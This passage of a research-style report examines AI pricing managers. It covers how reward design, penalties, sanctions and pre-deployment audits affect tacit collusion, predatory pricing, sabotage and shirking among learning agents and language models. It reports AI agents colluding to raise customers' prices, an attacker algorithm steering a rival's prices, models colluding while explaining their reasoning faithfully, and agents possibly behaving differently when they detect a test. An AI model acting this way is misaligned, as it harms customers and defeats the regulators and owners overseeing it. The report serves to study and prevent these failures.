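The attacker earned less with the shared objective. But a rival whose profits collapse will probably retrain its algorithm or switch it off. When both sides kept retraining, profits slowly fell. Rocher and colleagues therefore expect the shared objective to be more stable, since it gives the rival less reason to intervene.

Rocher and colleagues translate their results into everyday prices. In their example of access to scientific articles, readers pay €12 when the attacker pursues its own profit and €6 when it pursues shared profit. This experiment therefore doesn't show that customers pay more when a manager values its rival's profit. The own-profit attacker could charge €12 because it had learned to steer its rival's price even higher.

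The combined profits in the last two rows are also lower under the shared objective. This is odd because the attacker could have reused its own-profit strategy and achieved a higher average. It seems to have optimized for equal profits as well as high ones.

Rocher and colleagues suggest that authorities could presume that maximising shared profits is anticompetitive unless the firm can show otherwise. This presumption would target the reward itself, so authorities wouldn't have to prove that the firms had communicated.

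People also respond to rewards that include their competitors' profits. In an experiment by Bruttel and Schudy (2017), reported in *Competition within firms*, four subsidiaries of one parent company competed in the same market. The parent kept a share of their joint profit and decided how to divide the rest. When it divided the rest equally, each subsidiary had the same stake in its competitors' profits as in its own, and the outcome was close to collusion. But almost half of the parents used a proportional split.

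### Has anyone tested a reward for beating rivals?

The closest test comes from simulated financial trading. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, studied market makers, which offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap is the spread, and a smaller spread makes trading cheaper for customers. The study paired an agent that pursued its own profit with three kinds of opponent.

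| Opponent's reward | Average spread | First agent's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 4.24 | 219 | 223 |
| A mixture of its own profit and the first agent's losses | 4.28 | 215 | 219 |
| Only the first agent's losses | 3.65 | 105 | 234 |

The opponent that pursued only the first agent's losses cut the spread by 14% and the first agent's profit by about half. It also earned slightly more than the opponent that pursued its own profit, because it offered better prices and so won about three quarters of the trades. The profit-seeking agents had evidently missed a more profitable strategy. But against a different profit-seeking agent, the hostile opponent earned a little less than the profit-seeking opponent.

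The mixed reward is closer to what an owner might use, and it barely changed the spread. But the opponent chose the weights in the mixture, subject to a penalty for extreme choices. It put about 0.7 on its own profit and 0.3 on the first agent's losses, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.43. This is a poor test of θ, because the opponent could raise its reward by changing the weights instead of its prices.

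The experiment also can't show whether a peer-relative reward prevents tacit collusion. The agents couldn't see each other's prices, so they couldn't retaliate against a price cut. Wang and colleagues found no collusion between the profit-seeking agents, so there was none for a peer-relative reward to prevent. Only one agent in each pair had a reward that depended on its rival.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would put two learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, each rewarded with its own profit minus θ times its rival's. The test should compare their prices with the usual benchmark of 1.47, which is the competitive price for managers rewarded only for their own profit, as well as with the lower competitive price that the peer weight creates. At θ = 0.5, that lower price is 1.33. Managers charging 1.47 would be about a quarter of the way from 1.33 to the monopoly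 price, so they could look collusive even though customers paid no more than they would if two profit-only managers competed.

### Predatory pricing and sabotage

A peer weight can reward a manager for driving a rival out even if the firm never recovers the cost. Suppose a campaign of below-cost pricing would cost the manager's firm $300,000 and its rival $500,000. A profit-only manager would start it only if it expected to gain more than $300,000 later, perhaps by raising prices after the rival had closed. At θ = 0.5, the rival's loss adds $250,000 to the manager's reward, so later gains of just over $50,000 are enough. Above θ = 0.6, the campaign increases the manager's reward even without later gains.

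American law treats low prices as predatory only if the firm is likely to recover its losses, so a manager with a high peer weight could legally destroy a rival in a market where a manager rewarded only for profit would not try. Customers would benefit while the low prices lasted, and would keep much of that benefit if new firms could enter easily. In that case, the main losers would be the rival and the manager's own shareholders.

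An owner could reduce this incentive by counting a rival's losses as zero, so that the manager gains nothing from making a struggling firm lose more money. The owner could also keep subtracting a normal profit from the manager's reward for any rival that closes. The manager might still gain from the rival's exit, but mostly for the same reasons as a manager rewarded only for its own firm's profit.

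Peer-relative rewards also make sabotage attractive, as they can for human executives. An owner can limit this by restricting what the manager controls. Wang and colleagues' agents controlled only their own prices, so they could hurt a rival only by giving customers a better deal. An AI manager that also buys stock and deals with suppliers could hurt rivals in other ways. An owner could apply the peer weight only to a system that sets prices and leave purchasing to another system rewarded only for the firm's own profit, although the two systems might then work against each other.

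### Managers that take it easy together

Rewarding managers only for how they do compared with each other can also hurt the owner, because the managers can all do less work without losing any reward.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found this among fruit pickers who worked under two pay schemes. One paid a piece rate for what each person picked. Under the other, a relative scheme, a worker's pay fell as co-workers' average productivity rose (*Relative and Absolute Incentives*, a working paper on the same research). The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, so the employer got at least a third less output under the relative scheme.

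In a simplified example, ten pickers share $500 a day in proportion to what they pick. If each picks 100 kg, each gets $50. If one picks 110 kg instead, that picker gets $54.46 and the other nine lose about 50 cents each. If everybody picks only 67 kg, each still gets $50 for a third less work.

The pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends. But Bandiera and colleagues found that they held back only when they could monitor each other, which rules out pure altruism. A worker who expected others to notice extra effort, and perhaps respond to it, had a selfish reason to slow down.

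Regulators face a similar danger with yardstick competition, in which they judge a local monopoly by the costs of similar companies. The companies can protect themselves by all keeping their costs high. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) studied this problem experimentally in *Collusion under yardstick competition*.

AI managers don't get tired, but an owner might deduct the cost of computing time from the reward, or training might leave a model with a habit of stopping early. Suppose each of two managers could save its firm $10,000 by doing an analysis that reduces its own reward by $100. At θ = 1, a manager that does the analysis alone gains $9,900. If both do it, the savings cancel out in the comparison and each loses $100. Both managers would be better off if neither did the analysis, but their owners would together miss out on $20,000 in savings.

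Copies of one model could reach that outcome without monitoring each other. If each expects the other to make the same choice, it compares a reward of −$100 for doing the analysis with zero for skipping it, and skips it. Different models would need some way to notice and punish extra effort, which is harder than watching prices because a rival can't easily see how a firm cuts its costs.

This danger exists only at very high peer weights. If both copies do the analysis, each manager's reward changes by (1 − θ) × $10,000 − $100, which is positive at any θ below 0.99. But only weights close to 1 stop patient managers from colluding on price, so an owner or authority that sets θ high enough to protect customers may leave copies of one model with almost no reason to run their firms well.

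No experiment described here has tested whether copies would behave like the fruit pickers. There is also little evidence so far that language models choose prices by reasoning that their rival is a copy. It would still be safer to compare an AI manager with firms that use different models.

### A penalty for high prices

To discourage high prices without rewarding harm to rivals, an owner or authority can subtract from profit a penalty that grows with the overcharge. Garra tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1 in Calvano and colleagues' market. The penalty was the firm's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the average market price. The agents saw only their profit after the deduction, and nobody told them about the penalty.

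Garra compared it with two other measures: a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market, and a third seller that picked its prices at random around 1.47. Each measure had seven runs with the profit version of the instructions and seven with the sales version.

| Measure | Average price, profit version | Share of the distance to the monopoly price | Profit-version runs above the benchmark | Average price, sales version |
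|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The benchmark is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.38 with the third seller.

The penalty removed most of the overcharge in the profit version, though it took only about 4.7% of the agents' gross profit in the last 50 periods. Their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed the penalty, and they seem to have learned simply that very high prices earned less. The agents in the sales version were already pricing below the benchmark. Their prices rose slightly under the warning and the penalty, but this could be chance.

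Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but an authority can't easily add a firm to every market. The extra seller also pushed prices below the competitive benchmark, which could eventually drive firms out of the market.

These results are encouraging but preliminary, since they come from one model and only seven runs per condition. The penalty also relied on knowing the competitive price exactly. A real authority would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If the estimate were too high, managers could raise their prices to that level without a penalty, and the estimate might give them a price to coordinate on.

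Garra based the penalty on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which fixed fines don't affect the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but damages do. The textbook quantity market shows why. If the firms expect the same fine at every price above the competitive 1/3, they may as well charge the monopoly price of 1/2 whenever they collude. If they instead expect to pay back a fraction *m* of the overcharge on every unit, their most profitable joint price is

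1/2 − m/(6(1 − m)), for any m up to 1/2.

With triple damages and a one-in-eight chance of paying them, *m* is 0.375. This makes the full monopoly price unprofitable, but the firms can still gain a little by charging 0.40. When the chance of paying rises to one in six, *m* is 0.5 and the best joint price is the competitive one.

An owner who expects to pay damages for collusion has a reason to deduct them from the manager's reward. But lawful tacit collusion carries no damages, so an authority would have to require owners to penalize it.

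### Published rules and sanctions

*Institutional AI* did not change the agents' goal but added an outside system of rules to the two-product market in which language models had divided the products between them. It compared agents with no rules, agents whose prompts prohibited collusion, and agents subject to published rules with sanctions.

In the version with sanctions, a program checked output, prices and market shares for signs that the firms were dividing the market. A firm that triggered the rules received a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could return to good standing after a set time or by improving its conduct. Every round, the agents received a notice of their status and how to recover from a penalty, and the system kept a permanent log of its decisions.

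Across 90 runs per condition, the average level of collusion fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with sanctions, on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

The scale may overstate how much customers gained. It measures how far the firms specialise and how concentrated sales of each product become, which are the same signs the sanctions target. Two agents could avoid a fine by each selling a little of both products while keeping total output low. The prices customers pay would be a better test of the sanctions.

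*Institutional AI* uses the same condition for deterrence as the earlier example of fines. The chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost has to be at least the profit gained by colluding. In the textbook market, a system with a 50% chance of catching a firm in any week needs a sanction of at least $27,800, and that sanction has to reduce the manager's reward.

Because the agents received both fines and notices, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Garra's agents responded to a penalty that came with no notice, which suggests that the financial effect alone can be enough for at least one model. Garra's prompt warning also worked better than the written prohibition, perhaps because the warning mentioned monitoring, although the two experiments used different models and markets.

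An online marketplace could probably run such a system most easily, since it sees every seller's prices and can suspend sellers. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may have mixed incentives to lower prices. For firms that sell through their own shops or websites, a public authority would have to run the system.

### Testing managers before they set prices

An authority could also require an AI manager to pass a test before it makes decisions in a real market. Garra cites work by Hartline and colleagues (2024) on regulating pricing algorithms through audits, and *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 review by Idowu and colleagues that lists auditing as a way to prevent collusion between AI agents. These proposals have less evidence than penalties and sanctions do, because neither Garra nor *Institutional AI* tested whether certified agents go on to compete.

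A useful test would need a range of opponents, since both Q-learning algorithms and language models charge different prices depending on the opponent. The opponents should include copies of the manager itself, since rival firms may buy the same one. They should also include a program like Rocher and colleagues' attacker, because a manager that would never raise prices on its own could still follow a rival that had learned to lead it to higher prices.

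A test for collusion also needs enough runs. If a manager colludes in 5% of markets, a test of 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing it. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That many runs is practical in a simple simulated market, but much less so in a long business simulation like Vending-Bench Arena. Reading the manager's explanations can't replace these runs, because Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that language models can describe their reasoning accurately and still collude.

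A certificate would cover only the system that passed. Changing the prompt, the reward or the model could change its prices, so an authority would have to decide which updates require a new test. The authority would also need to keep checking real prices, since a manager that detects a test may behave differently with real customers.
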